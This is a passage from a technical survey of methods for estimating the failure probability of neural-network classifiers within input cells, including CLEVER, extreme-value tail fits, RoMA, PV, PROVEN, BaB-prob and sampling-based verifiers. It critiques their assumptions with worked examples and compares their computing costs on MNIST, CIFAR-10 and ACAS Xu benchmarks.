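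The same thing can happen by accident. Some networks use S-shaped functions that flatten out for large inputs, and a computer may round the tiny remaining slope to zero. As Goodfellow points out, CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't prove one. It gives no warning when the rounding happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the tool is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can round the sampled image as usual but skip the rounding when computing the gradient. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses the labels' raw scores, before they pass through the final function, where flattening most often occurs. They added that random sampling tends to reach points outside small regions where the gradient is masked.

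They tested the remedy on a DenseNet with 100 ImageNet photographs. The average score for the closest rival label fell from 0.142 to 0.102 when they reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3, and to 0.115 when they instead compressed the images as JPEGs. Neither change made the network look more robust, whereas masking would have done so without the remedy.

The reply deals with a rounding step that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about such a step might get reasonable estimates, and the objection about silent failures still stands. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), researchers who suspected masking still had to design a special attack to confirm it, which was often difficult and slow.

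The corrected score also describes a slightly different network from the one in use, because it treats the colour steps as a smooth slope. With 3-bit colour, a minute change can make a pixel just below a step jump by an eighth of the full range, and many pixels can jump at once. The score leaves out these jumps, so the deployed network may misclassify points closer to the input than the score indicates.

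### Comparing CLEVER with proven values

On very small networks, researchers can compare CLEVER with the true Lipschitz constant. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that computes proven lower and upper bounds on the constant and accounts for its own rounding errors.

In one experiment, ReLU networks with one input were trained to fit a curve through 11 points, and their steepest slope between −5 and 5 was measured as training progressed. CLEVER's estimates of this slope were almost always slightly low, by about 1% on average, which overstates safety.

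For a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER's estimate after 251 rounds of training was about 127, which is about 52 times the proven value of 2.4456. Its estimates for all the other rounds were below 4. Zhou and colleagues point out that without a proven value, nobody could have told whether the jump was real, because training is random and can produce real jumps.

This mistake happens to be in the safe direction, since it would shrink the estimated distance to an error. But it occurred with a single input, over a wide and ordinary range. One possible cause is the problem with ReLU networks described above. With only one input, most batches probably contain the steepest slope, and the endpoint of a curve fitted to 500 nearly identical maxima can fall almost anywhere.

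Zhou and colleagues also deliberately chose a difficult region, a square with a half-width of 10^-7 where the boundaries between linear pieces cross. CLEVER's estimate there was 12.7% too low, while three methods with sound theory but ordinary floating-point arithmetic gave estimates 87% too low. CLEVER was almost exact on a small MNIST network, but that test was easy. The proven method solved it without dividing the region, which means that the size of the gradient was the same throughout and there was nothing to extrapolate.

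### Extrapolating the margin to zero

Extreme value theory can also estimate λ_i itself if the assessor applies it to the margins instead of the gradients. The assessor draws inputs from the cell, records their margins, and chooses a low threshold u that only a small share p of them fall below. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to those lowest margins describes how far below u they go. An error has a margin at least u below the threshold, so the estimate is

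λ_i = p × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or 0 if the fitted tail ends before the margin reaches zero.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 draws have margins below the threshold of 2, so p is 0.01. These margins are on average 0.3 below the threshold, and none is negative. If the best estimate of ξ is −0.1, its standard error with 100 values is about 0.09, and a 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.08. Every value of ξ in the following table lies inside that interval, with σ chosen to keep the average distance below the threshold at 0.3.

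| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Lowest possible margin | Estimated λ_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.285 | none | 2.4 × 10^-5 |
| 0 | 0.30 | none | 1.3 × 10^-5 |
| −0.1 | 0.33 | −1.3 | 9.0 × 10^-7 |
| −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0 |

About one input in 80,000 is an error if ξ is 0, whereas errors are impossible if ξ is −0.2. The sample is compatible with both values, and on its own it establishes only that λ_i is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The assessor could check by drawing another million inputs, which would contain about 13 errors if ξ were 0. For much rarer errors, that check would require too many inputs, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on ξ.

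The zero in the last row is especially tempting to accept, but it is unproven. A continuous margin always has a minimum in a cell, so the true tail must end there. Whether that minimum is above or below zero determines whether the cell contains a misclassified input, and a fitted curve can only estimate it.

More data may not help, because the theory's limit may lie far beyond any practical sample. Suppose the margin is a linear function of 784 pixels with equal influence. If inputs are drawn uniformly from the cell, the margin is very nearly normal, and its lowest value in the cell is about 48 standard deviations below its average. Even with unlimited data, a generalized Pareto distribution matched to the mean and variance of the lowest 1% would have a ξ of about −0.09, and its tail would end only 6.3 standard deviations below the average.

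| Distance from the average margin to zero | True λ_i | Fitted λ_i |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | about 3 × 10^-7 | 6.5 × 10^-8 |
| 6 standard deviations | about 10^-9 | 1.5 × 10^-14 |
| 6.5 standard deviations | about 4 × 10^-11 | 0 |

The fitted estimate is at first within a factor of five of the true value, then tens of thousands of times too low, and finally zero for a cell that contains misclassifications. A more extreme threshold would reduce the estimation error but leave fewer draws to fit.

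Few published papers appear to fit generalized Pareto tails to classifier margins, so there is little evidence about how often real networks behave better or worse than these examples.

### Fitting a normal curve to the scores

In the linear example, a normal curve fitted to the whole sample would have given nearly correct answers. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates the probability of error this way, using the network's confidence scores instead of its margins. Confidence scores are positive numbers, one for each label, that add up to 1.

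RoMA draws random inputs, usually 1,000, around a given image and runs the network on each one. For each one, it records the highest confidence given to any label other than the one the network chose for the original image. It then checks whether these confidences could have come from a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.

If the scores fail the normality test, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^k − 1)/k, or with its logarithm if k is 0. Standard software chooses the power k that makes the transformed scores look most normal. RoMA then retests the scores and reports a failure if they still do not pass. Otherwise, it calculates their mean and standard deviation, applies the same transformation to a confidence threshold such as 60%, and uses the normal distribution to calculate the probability that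 a score exceeds that threshold.

Like simple sampling, the method needs only the network's outputs. The transformation is essential. In a test of the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 photographs, the untransformed scores passed for only 1,282 of 10,000 images. With the transformation, RoMA completed 90.48% of the images when each pixel could change by up to 0.04, and 82% in an experiment with changes of various sizes.

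Levy and Katz found that the average estimated probability of a confident error differed greatly between categories, at 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. Images within a category also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points for cats, so a minority of fragile images probably accounts for much of the average. The averages exclude every image for which RoMA failed, but an assessor would still need a value of λ_i for those cells.

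Failures were more common when the permitted changes were very small or very large. Levy and Katz suspect that tiny changes leave the scores almost identical, so the transformation has little variation to act on. This could be a problem for reliability models because they use small cells.

RoMA's result also differs from λ_i because it counts an error only if the network's confidence in a wrong label exceeds a threshold. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. In their worked example, the highest confidence in a wrong label had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and RoMA estimated a 4.1% chance that it would exceed 60%. But any label with more than half of the total confidence wins. On the same normal curve, a wrong label has more than 50% confidence in about 49% of draws, so λ_i is at least about 0.49 if the original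 label was correct.

Lowering the threshold to 50% solves the problem only when there are two labels. With ten labels, a wrong label can have the highest confidence at just 30%. Fitting the curve to the margin would remove the need to choose a threshold. An assessor would also have to measure the scores against the cell's correct label, because RoMA uses the network's own label for the original image, which may be wrong.

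### Beyond the range of the sample

The normality test cannot guarantee that RoMA's results are sound, although Levy and Katz state that it does. A pass means only that the test found no clear departure from a normal distribution in the sample, and a sample of 1,000 draws contains almost no information about events rarer than one in a thousand.

Suppose in one cell the wrong confidence follows a normal curve with its mean 6 standard deviations below the threshold, except in a pocket of probability 0.0001 where the network is confidently wrong. About 90% of samples of 1,000 would miss the pocket. RoMA would then estimate a λ_i of about 10^-9, which is 100,000 times too low. Counting the errors in the same samples would give an upper bound of 0.003, which is correct.

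The estimate can also be too high. A normal curve never reaches zero, so RoMA gives a positive probability of error even for a cell that a verifier has proved free of errors. If the threshold is 5 standard deviations above the mean, that probability is about 3 × 10^-7.

Even when the scores are normal, the sample size limits the precision of the estimate. Levy and Katz developed RoMA with certification in mind and cite an aviation limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. A probability of 10^-9 corresponds to a distance of about 6 standard deviations from the mean. With 1,000 draws, sampling error alone gives that distance a 95% interval from about 5.7 to 6.3, and the probabilities at the two ends differ by a factor of almost 30. Estimating the power k from the same data adds further uncertainty. RoMA reports a single figure without an interval.

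When the scores fail the normality test, Levy and Katz suggest that a larger sample may sometimes help. But if the scores are not normally distributed, a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect it. Repeating the procedure with new samples until one passes would be worse, because it selects samples that happen not to show the departure from normality.

None of the three published experiments compares RoMA's estimates with a direct count of errors in a much larger sample. The average probabilities they report are around 1%, which simple sampling could have measured for each image with a few thousand more draws. A natural first test of any fitted tail would be to fit the curve to 1,000 draws, predict how many errors a million new draws will contain, and then count them. Agreement would support the fit down to probabilities of about 10^-5, but an estimate of 10^-9 would still depend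 on the curve keeping its shape over the remaining four orders of magnitude.

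## Proven bounds on the failure probability

Probabilistic verification computes a lower and an upper bound on λ_i and proves that the true value lies between them.

Most methods extend branch and bound. An ordinary verifier stops at the first counterexample, but a probabilistic one continues and sorts the pieces of the cell into all correct, all wrong and undecided. The total probability of the all-wrong pieces is a lower bound on λ_i, and adding the probability of the undecided pieces gives an upper bound.

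### Three rounds on a square cell

One example is a square cell, rescaled so that both inputs x and y run from 0 to 1, with a uniform distribution and a margin of 1.4 − x − y. The network misclassifies inputs where x + y is above 1.4. That region is a triangle in one corner with an area of 0.18, so λ_i is 0.18. The verifier isn't given this region or its area, but it can bound the margin over any box.

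The first round cuts the cell into four squares with sides of 0.5. In the lower-left square, x + y is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.4 and every input is classified correctly. In each of the other three squares, the margin is positive in some places and negative in others, so these squares stay undecided and λ_i could be anything from 0 to 0.75.

The second round cuts those three squares into 12 smaller ones. Six are all correct, five are undecided, and the one in the top-right corner is all wrong because x + y is at least 1.5 there. The third round cuts the five undecided squares into 20, of which nine are all correct, two are all wrong and nine are undecided.

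| Round | Boxes checked | Proven correct | Proven wrong | Undecided | Bounds on λ_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.766 | 0.094 | 0.141 | 0.094 to 0.234 |

The undecided share is the gap between the two bounds. It roughly halves in each round because only the squares that touch the error boundary remain undecided, and each round leaves about twice as many of them, each with a quarter of the area. Shrinking the gap to 10^-6 in this cell would take 21 rounds and about 10 million boxes.

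The proofs don't depend on how inputs are distributed within the cell. If inputs are three times as common in the right half of the square as in the left, an assessor can keep the results from the third round and reweight the boxes, which changes the bounds to 0.141 and 0.336. With random sampling, the assessor would have to reweight the draws or take new ones, then recalculate the confidence bound.

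The method needs much more computation as the number of inputs grows. If each round halves every side of every undecided box, the number of boxes along a typical boundary grows by a factor of 2^(d − 1) in d dimensions, while the gap only halves. Making the gap ten times smaller takes about 10 times as many boxes with two inputs, 10,000 times as many with five, and 100 million times as many with nine. Images have so many inputs that even the first round is infeasible.

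### Why an exact answer is harder than a proof

Finding λ_i exactly is a counting problem. Suppose a network reads ten true-or-false inputs and errs exactly on the assignments that solve a logic puzzle. A verifier only has to determine whether at least one of the 1,024 possible assignments is a solution. Under a uniform distribution, λ_i is the number of solutions divided by 1,024, so computing it exactly also gives the number of solutions.

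Computer scientists call the class of such counting problems #P (pronounced "sharp P"). Counting the solutions also shows whether any exist, so counting is at least as hard as answering the yes-or-no question. It can be much harder, because for some kinds of puzzle, finding one solution is easy but counting them all is as hard as any problem in #P.

#DNN verification is the problem of computing what share of a region's inputs has a given property when the inputs are uniformly distributed. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, cite a proof by Marzari and others that this problem is #P-complete, which means that it belongs to #P and is at least as hard as every other problem in #P. Probabilistic verification also allows other distributions, so it is at least as hard as #DNN verification.

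Like NP-hardness, this result concerns the worst case, and Boetius and colleagues point out that it doesn't determine which problems are solvable in practice. It also concerns exact answers. The difficulty comes from requiring certainty, since about 10,000 random draws are enough to estimate any λ_i to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the network.

### Choosing where to cut

Choosing boxes well can avoid much of this work. PV, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, always works on the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because settling those tightens the bounds most. It processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor and checks each one using linear bounds. It can choose which input to split by testing each possible cut with interval arithmetic, which takes little compute, and picking the one that looks most helpful.

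PV can stop as soon as the bounds show whether λ_i is below the assessor's threshold. In the square cell, two rounds are enough to prove that λ_i is below 0.5. Boetius and colleagues prove that, with suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes, PV eventually determines whether λ_i is above or below any given threshold, except when λ_i equals the threshold or exact ties have a positive probability.

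PV requires an input distribution for which it can calculate the probability of a box. These distributions include independent inputs, many mixtures of simple distributions and, after a change of coordinates, correlated Gaussian inputs. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that PV doesn't account for rounding errors when it adds the probabilities, so its bounds are proven only for exact arithmetic.

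On a set of problems based on the five-input ACAS Xu networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. It also took less than a minute on fairness problems that another tool, FairSquare, couldn't solve in 15 minutes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to decide where to split an undecided box. They run the network on points from the box and favour those whose outputs lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. They then fit a regression tree, which splits the box along one input at a time so that the samples in each part have similar outputs. A verifier checks every part without relying on the samples, so a badly placed split can slow the computation but can't make the bounds wrong.

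The experiments tested one safety property on nine ACAS Xu networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons and Gaussian inputs. The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the failure probability ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, and each network took 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier method, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took 145 to 747 seconds.

On four problems for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the new method took at most 34 seconds but left gaps of 0.08 to 0.65. ProbStar's gaps on the same problems were 0.36 to 0.83. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very rapidly as inputs are added.

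The gaps are wide partly because the method stops once every undecided box has a probability at or below a set limit, even if thousands remain. For ACAS Xu the limit was 10^-5, so a gap of 0.076 means that at least 7,600 boxes were still undecided. The smallest gap came from the network on which the researchers had tuned their settings by trying 250 combinations.

In their comparison, plain branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This is consistent with PV's 21 seconds, because the plain version always cut the longest side, without PV's rule for finding helpful cuts, and had to shrink every undecided box below the limit instead of settling one threshold.

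For the network with the smallest gap, the proven upper bound on the failure probability is 0.015. About 600 random draws without an error would support the same bound with 99.99% confidence. A proof removes the remaining 0.01% of doubt, but a reliability claim for critical use usually needs a λ_i far below 0.015. Proving a bound that low by splitting boxes would take much longer, even with five inputs.

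### One linear bound for the whole cell

PROVEN, a method from 2018, avoids cutting altogether. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from the linear bounds that a verifier already computes. Let A(x) be a linear function that is never above the margin anywhere in the cell. Whenever the margin is negative, A(x) must be negative too, so

λ_i ≤ P(A(X) < 0).

A linear function that is never below the margin similarly gives a lower bound on λ_i. These probabilities are much easier to handle than λ_i itself, because a linear function of independent inputs is a weighted sum of them.

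For images, PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far such a sum is likely to stray from its average. Let μ be the value of A at the centre of the cell, ε the half-width of the cell, and a_j the weight of pixel j. If the pixels vary independently and symmetrically around the centre, and μ is positive, then

λ_i ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε² Σ a_j²)).

Suppose there are 784 pixels and each can change A by at most 1 in either direction. If μ is 200, the lowest value of A in the cell is 200 − 784 = −584, so an ordinary verifier using this bound would leave the cell undecided. PROVEN's formula gives an upper bound on λ_i of about 8 × 10^-12. A can fall by 200 only if the pixels' combined effect is strongly weighted toward lowering it, which almost never happens when 784 pixels vary independently.

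PROVEN therefore avoids the volume problem that makes a partly verified image cell useless, and it needs almost no extra computation. But its formula assumes that the pixels vary independently. A change in lighting shifts many pixels together, and the formula would then give a failure probability that is far too low.

The gains on real networks were smaller than in this example. The table gives the largest half-width, averaged over ten images, that Weng and colleagues could certify at each of three failure probabilities.

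| Network (layers × neurons) | No errors | At most 0.0001 | At most 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 0.0531 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

Accepting a failure probability of 0.0001 increased the half-width by 79% on the smallest network but only 11% on the deepest. Raising it to 0.95 added very little more. This is probably because A has to stay below the margin throughout the cell, so it gets looser as the cell grows. Once the value of A at the centre falls to zero, the formula gives no information. On deep networks, PROVEN helps only with cells slightly too large for an ordinary proof.

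The 0.0001 level, which Weng and colleagues describe as "99.99% confidence", is a proven limit on the share of inputs that fail, not a confidence level in the sampling sense. The limit covers only one rival label at a time, so for a classifier with ten labels, an assessor has to add the bounds for all nine rivals to get an upper bound on λ_i.

The version for Gaussian inputs has a further problem, because the linear bounds hold only inside the cell and Gaussian inputs can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues limit each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the half-width, which keeps 99.7% of that pixel's values inside. With 784 independent pixels at that limit, only about 12% of images have every pixel inside. A valid bound on λ_i would have to count the other 88% as possible errors or apply only to a distribution cut off at the edge of the cell.

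### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

PROVEN gives only the trivial bounds 0 and 1 on λ_i for the two-neuron classifier from earlier if the correct label scores 0.9. The margin is then 0.9 − |x| on a cell from −1 to 1, so the true λ_i is 0.1. The linear lower bound on the margin is −0.1 everywhere, which gives an upper bound on λ_i of 1. The linear upper bound on the margin is 0.9 everywhere, which gives a lower bound on λ_i of 0.

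A single split on the first neuron fixes this. When the neuron is on, x is at least 0 and the margin is exactly 0.9 − x, so errors occur for x between 0.9 and 1, with probability 0.05. When it is off, errors at the other end of the cell also have probability 0.05. The total is 0.1, which is the exact failure probability.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025) build on this idea in *BaB-prob*. The method keeps a list of cases, each defined by which neurons are on or off, and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of each. It then splits the case with the widest gap between its bounds. The gap closes once the method has fixed every unstable neuron in a case, so the method must finish, although it may need very many splits.

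The method has two versions. One splits the earliest unstable neurons first and did better on fully connected networks. The other also estimates how much each split will improve the bounds, and did better on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and have far more neurons per layer. On some convolutional networks, it needed about a hundredth as many splits as the first.

Wang and Tsiotras compared both versions of BaB-prob with PROVEN and PV. Each method had 120 seconds on a modern graphics processor to decide whether the failure probability under small Gaussian noise was at most 0.05. The table shows the share of problems each method solved, using the better version of BaB-prob for each set.

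| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers of 64 channels | 784 | 37% | 0% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

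Splitting inputs worked best on networks with four or five inputs, and splitting neurons worked best on those with 30 or more. The comparison may understate PV's performance, because PV relies on processing many boxes at once and in these tests processed only four or eight at a time on nearly all the networks. A larger batch might have helped with the 30 inputs of SafeNLP, but PV would very likely still have done poorly on images.

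For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers checked each image against one randomly chosen rival label. The success rates would probably be lower if the method had to rule out all nine rival labels.

BaB-prob has another weakness that matters more for reliability claims, which is that its final answer carries a statistical confidence instead of being a proof. When PV cuts the inputs into boxes, the probability of each box is a simple product. The regions in BaB-prob have many slanted sides, one for each neuron that the method has fixed, and their exact probabilities are hard to compute in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each probability by Monte Carlo with 100,000 samples.

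The researchers report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems solved. They also counted a problem as solved if the method reached an answer but ran out of time before the confidence reached that level. The true confidence is harder to know because the formula requires the true probabilities, and the researchers used estimates instead. The method also checks its confidence repeatedly and stops once it is high enough, which an ordinary confidence formula doesn't account for.

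If a statistical answer is acceptable, simple sampling is far easier. If a network of any size makes no errors on 180 random inputs, λ_i is at most 0.05 with 99.99% confidence. BaB-prob has an advantage over sampling only where it can compute the probabilities of its cases exactly.

### When samples replace part of the proof

Other methods use sampling inside the verifier. Linear bounds are loose because of the range that the verifier assumes for each unstable neuron. Marzari and colleagues run the network on random inputs from the cell, record the lowest and highest value at each neuron, and use that narrower range instead of the proven one. In their small example network, this raised the lower bound on the output from −42 to −34.4, closer to the true minimum of −33.

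The sampled range can miss extreme values, so the resulting bound can be wrong. Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees about how often this happens.

The weaker guarantee has two settings, a share R and a probability ψ. With probability at least ψ over the choice of samples, the linear bound holds for at least a share R of the inputs in the cell. It may be wrong by any amount on the rest. If the bound is positive throughout the cell, the assessor can therefore conclude with confidence ψ that λ_i is at most 1 − R, but not that it is 0.

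Simple sampling supports the same conclusion with fewer samples. With R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, 4,603 draws are enough for any network, provided it classifies all of them correctly. Marzari and colleagues' formula divides the permitted error among all the neurons, so a network with 2,048 neurons would need about 25 million samples for each one.

The formula is also slightly too optimistic because it uses a 1940s result by the statistician Samuel Wilks about how much of a population lies above the lowest value in a sample, while the method needs to know how much lies between the lowest and highest values. For a single neuron, 4,603 samples give a probability of about 94%, not 99%, that at least 99.9% of the inputs lie between those two values. Reaching 99% takes 6,636 samples.

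The stronger guarantee covers every input in the cell. The method widens each sampled range to allow for values beyond it, using extreme value theory. At the lower end, it extends the range by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest values in the sample, p is the permitted chance of error, and a describes how quickly values become rare near the minimum. For a network with m neurons, the claim is that all the ranges are correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2mp. If the final bound is then positive throughout the cell, λ_i is 0 with at least that confidence.

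This guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples, and only if the values near the minimum follow the assumed pattern. It can fail if the samples miss a narrow region.

The printed formula also appears to have the wrong exponent, −a instead of −1/a. Suppose a neuron adds two independent, uniformly distributed inputs, so that a is 2. If p is 0.05, the range should reach the true minimum 95% of the time, but with the printed exponent it does so only about 81% of the time. With five inputs, this falls to 28%. If the software follows the printed formula, its stated confidence is much too high.

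Marzari and colleagues report that their method, with a stated confidence of at least 99%, certified regions up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN did on MNIST and CIFAR networks, and up to 3.62 times as large as ordinary verifiers did. It also answered competition problems on which the leading verifiers had failed, though those answers hold only with the stated level of confidence.

A related method, ε-ProVe, uses sampling to list the safe parts of a region. Like PV, it divides the region into boxes, but it accepts a box as safe when all the inputs sampled from it are safe. Boetius and colleagues classify it as "probably sound" because it gives a confidence interval for the safe share of the region instead of proven bounds.

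Even when the sampling works as intended, each accepted box in such a list may contain errors in up to a share 1 − R of its volume. A box may also exceed this limit, with probability 1 − ψ. This second risk grows with the number of boxes. If an assessor accepts 1,000 boxes at 99% confidence each, about ten could exceed the limit. To be 99% sure of the whole list, the assessor would need about 99.999% confidence for each box, which takes only 2.5 times as many samples per box.

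Randomized smoothing, which Marzari and colleagues also use for comparison, certifies a classifier built from the original network. This classifier adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough majority, the winner is provably the same for every input within a certain distance. Sampling only estimates the majority, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. The guarantee applies to the vote, so the original network may still misclassify many inputs within that distance. An assessor can use it to set λ_i to 0 only if the voting classifier is the one in use, the certified region covers the whole cell, and the winning label is correct. The usual version measures Euclidean distance, so, as with CLEVER, the certified distance would have to be at least 28ε for a 784-pixel cell.

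## Computing cost over thousands of cells

All these methods work on one cell at a time, while a reliability model needs estimates for thousands of them. At three minutes per cell, 170,000 cells would take almost a year on one machine.

### The published running times

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues listed the time per cell for each of their five datasets. Multiplying this by the number of cells gives the total time for one machine that processes them one at a time.

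| Dataset | Cells | Method | Seconds per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 62,500 | Simple sampling | 0.04 | 42 minutes |
| First synthetic dataset | 62,500 | Simple sampling | 0.03 | 31 minutes |
| Second synthetic dataset | 250,000 | Simple sampling | 0.04 | 2.8 hours |
| MNIST | 170,000 | Multilevel splitting | 0.43 | 20 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | Multilevel splitting | 6.74 | 43 hours |

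These totals are modest, and since each cell can be processed independently, ten machines would finish in a tenth of the time. But the MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs are surprisingly fast, given that Webb and colleagues needed a few minutes per estimate using the same splitting method on small networks for the same datasets. At three minutes per cell, the MNIST run would take 354 days and the CIFAR-10 run 48 days.

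The published results don't include the number of samples or moves behind the faster times, so readers can only infer what accuracy those times allow. Webb and colleagues' simple sampling runs made 5 billion draws in about 20 minutes, or about 4.2 million forward passes per second. At that speed, one stage of splitting with their main settings would take about 2.4 seconds. In 0.43 seconds, the same machine could make about 1.8 million passes, less than a fifth of the number needed for one stage.

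The next table shows what 1.8 million passes could achieve with 250 moves per sample, the lowest number that gave Webb and colleagues acceptable accuracy on MNIST. The splitting errors assume perfect mixing, so real errors would be larger.

| λ_i | Samples per stage | Relative error of splitting | Simple sampling with the same passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,400 | 11% | 2.4% relative error |
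| 10^-6 | 1,200 | 21% | about 2 errors expected |
| 10^-8 | 900 | 28% | 98% chance of no errors |

A 28% error in one cell is tolerable when the goal is a sum over 170,000 cells, because random errors in different cells largely cancel, though a bias from slow mixing would not.

The networks' frequent errors probably explain much of the speed. The average λ_i was 0.107 on MNIST and 0.238 on CIFAR-10, and splitting can produce its estimate without moving any samples if at least a tenth of the first draws are errors. In a cell with the average λ_i, 1,000 simple draws would have given a relative error of about 9% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10. However, λ_i may vary widely between cells. If the network were wrong throughout a tenth of the cells and nearly perfect in the rest, splitting would still need many stages in the rest.

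It is also unclear how much work the 0.43 seconds covers. For images, Zhao and colleagues defined cells in a compressed version of the data with 8 or 16 dimensions. They set each cell's λ_i to the average over boxes around "a large number" of images decoded from that cell. If one cell involved 100 boxes, each box would get about 18,000 passes at the speed above. At 250 moves per sample, that is enough for one stage with 72 samples.

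Dong and colleagues later listed the same times for single boxes, 0.43 and 6.74 seconds, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist attacks. Splitting should take longer on the more robust networks, so the identical figures suggest that the times are rough estimates rather than separate measurements.

Both image runs therefore show that the reliability model needs a manageable amount of computation for networks that often misclassify inputs within their cells. They are weak evidence of how much computation it would need for a network reliable enough for critical use, where most cells would require either sampling all the way down to a tiny probability or a proof.

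### Evaluating fewer cells

Zhao and colleagues ranked the MNIST cells by weight and evaluated only the heaviest 170,000, which did not cover the whole input space. They suggest continuing until the evaluated cells hold, say, 99% of the operational probability. The assessor can then set λ_i for each remaining cell to 1 or to the average of the evaluated cells.

The first choice is safe but adds 0.01 to λ, which is 100 times a target of 10^-4. To meet that target under the first choice, the omitted cells would together have to hold less than 0.01% of the probability. The second choice adds much less, but it assumes the network does as well on unusual inputs as on common ones. This assumption is hard to defend because training data usually contains fewer unusual inputs.

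Dong and colleagues instead choose boxes at random and take a weighted average. The number of boxes needed then depends on how much λ_i varies between them, not on how many boxes exist. If the weights are equal and λ_i has a standard deviation of 0.3, a sample of 900 boxes estimates λ with a standard error of 0.01 and takes 1.7 hours at 6.74 seconds per box.

Random selection works less well for a reliable classifier. If the network fails completely in one in every 10,000 boxes and never elsewhere, λ is 0.0001, but a sample of 900 boxes has a 91% chance of missing every bad box. To have a 95% chance of including one, the assessor would need to sample about 30,000 boxes, which would take 56 hours. Spending more time on each box would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the boxes outside the sample.

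Dong and colleagues also give a formula for how the amount of computation grows. For each box, it adds the number of network runs to the number of data points used to estimate the operational profile. For splitting, the formula leaves out the moves and counts only the samples per stage times the number of stages, which makes splitting appear to need far less computation than simple sampling. For a λ_i of 10^-8 at Webb and colleagues' main settings, the formula gives 80,000 runs instead of 80 million.

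### Verifier time limits at scale

A verifier's running time varies much more between cells than the time for a fixed number of draws. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The table applies those limits to 170,000 cells, assuming that every cell uses all of its time.

| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | Limit per problem | 170,000 cells at the limit |
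|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 39 days |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 228 days |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 197 days |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 2.6 years |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s on average | 6.5 years |

The time limits don't rise steadily with network size because designers chose many of them to fit a total of six hours per test set. The ACAS Xu limit shows how much verifiers have improved since 2017, when the original experiments took from seconds to days per problem and some never finished.

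The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, leaving 6.2% undecided. The runner-up left 7.9% undecided and the third-placed tool 20.6%. These shares are a poor guide to how many ordinary cells would be left undecided. Some test-set designers had removed the problems that simple linear bounds could prove, which makes a test set harder than a random selection of cells. Others had removed problems on which a standard attack finds an error.

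One designer's preparation of a new test set is a better guide. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks came in two widths and were trained to be easy to verify. In the table, the share with an error nearby is the correctly classified images minus the proven and undecided ones.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Network | Correctly classified | Proven error-free | Error nearby | Undecided |
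|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
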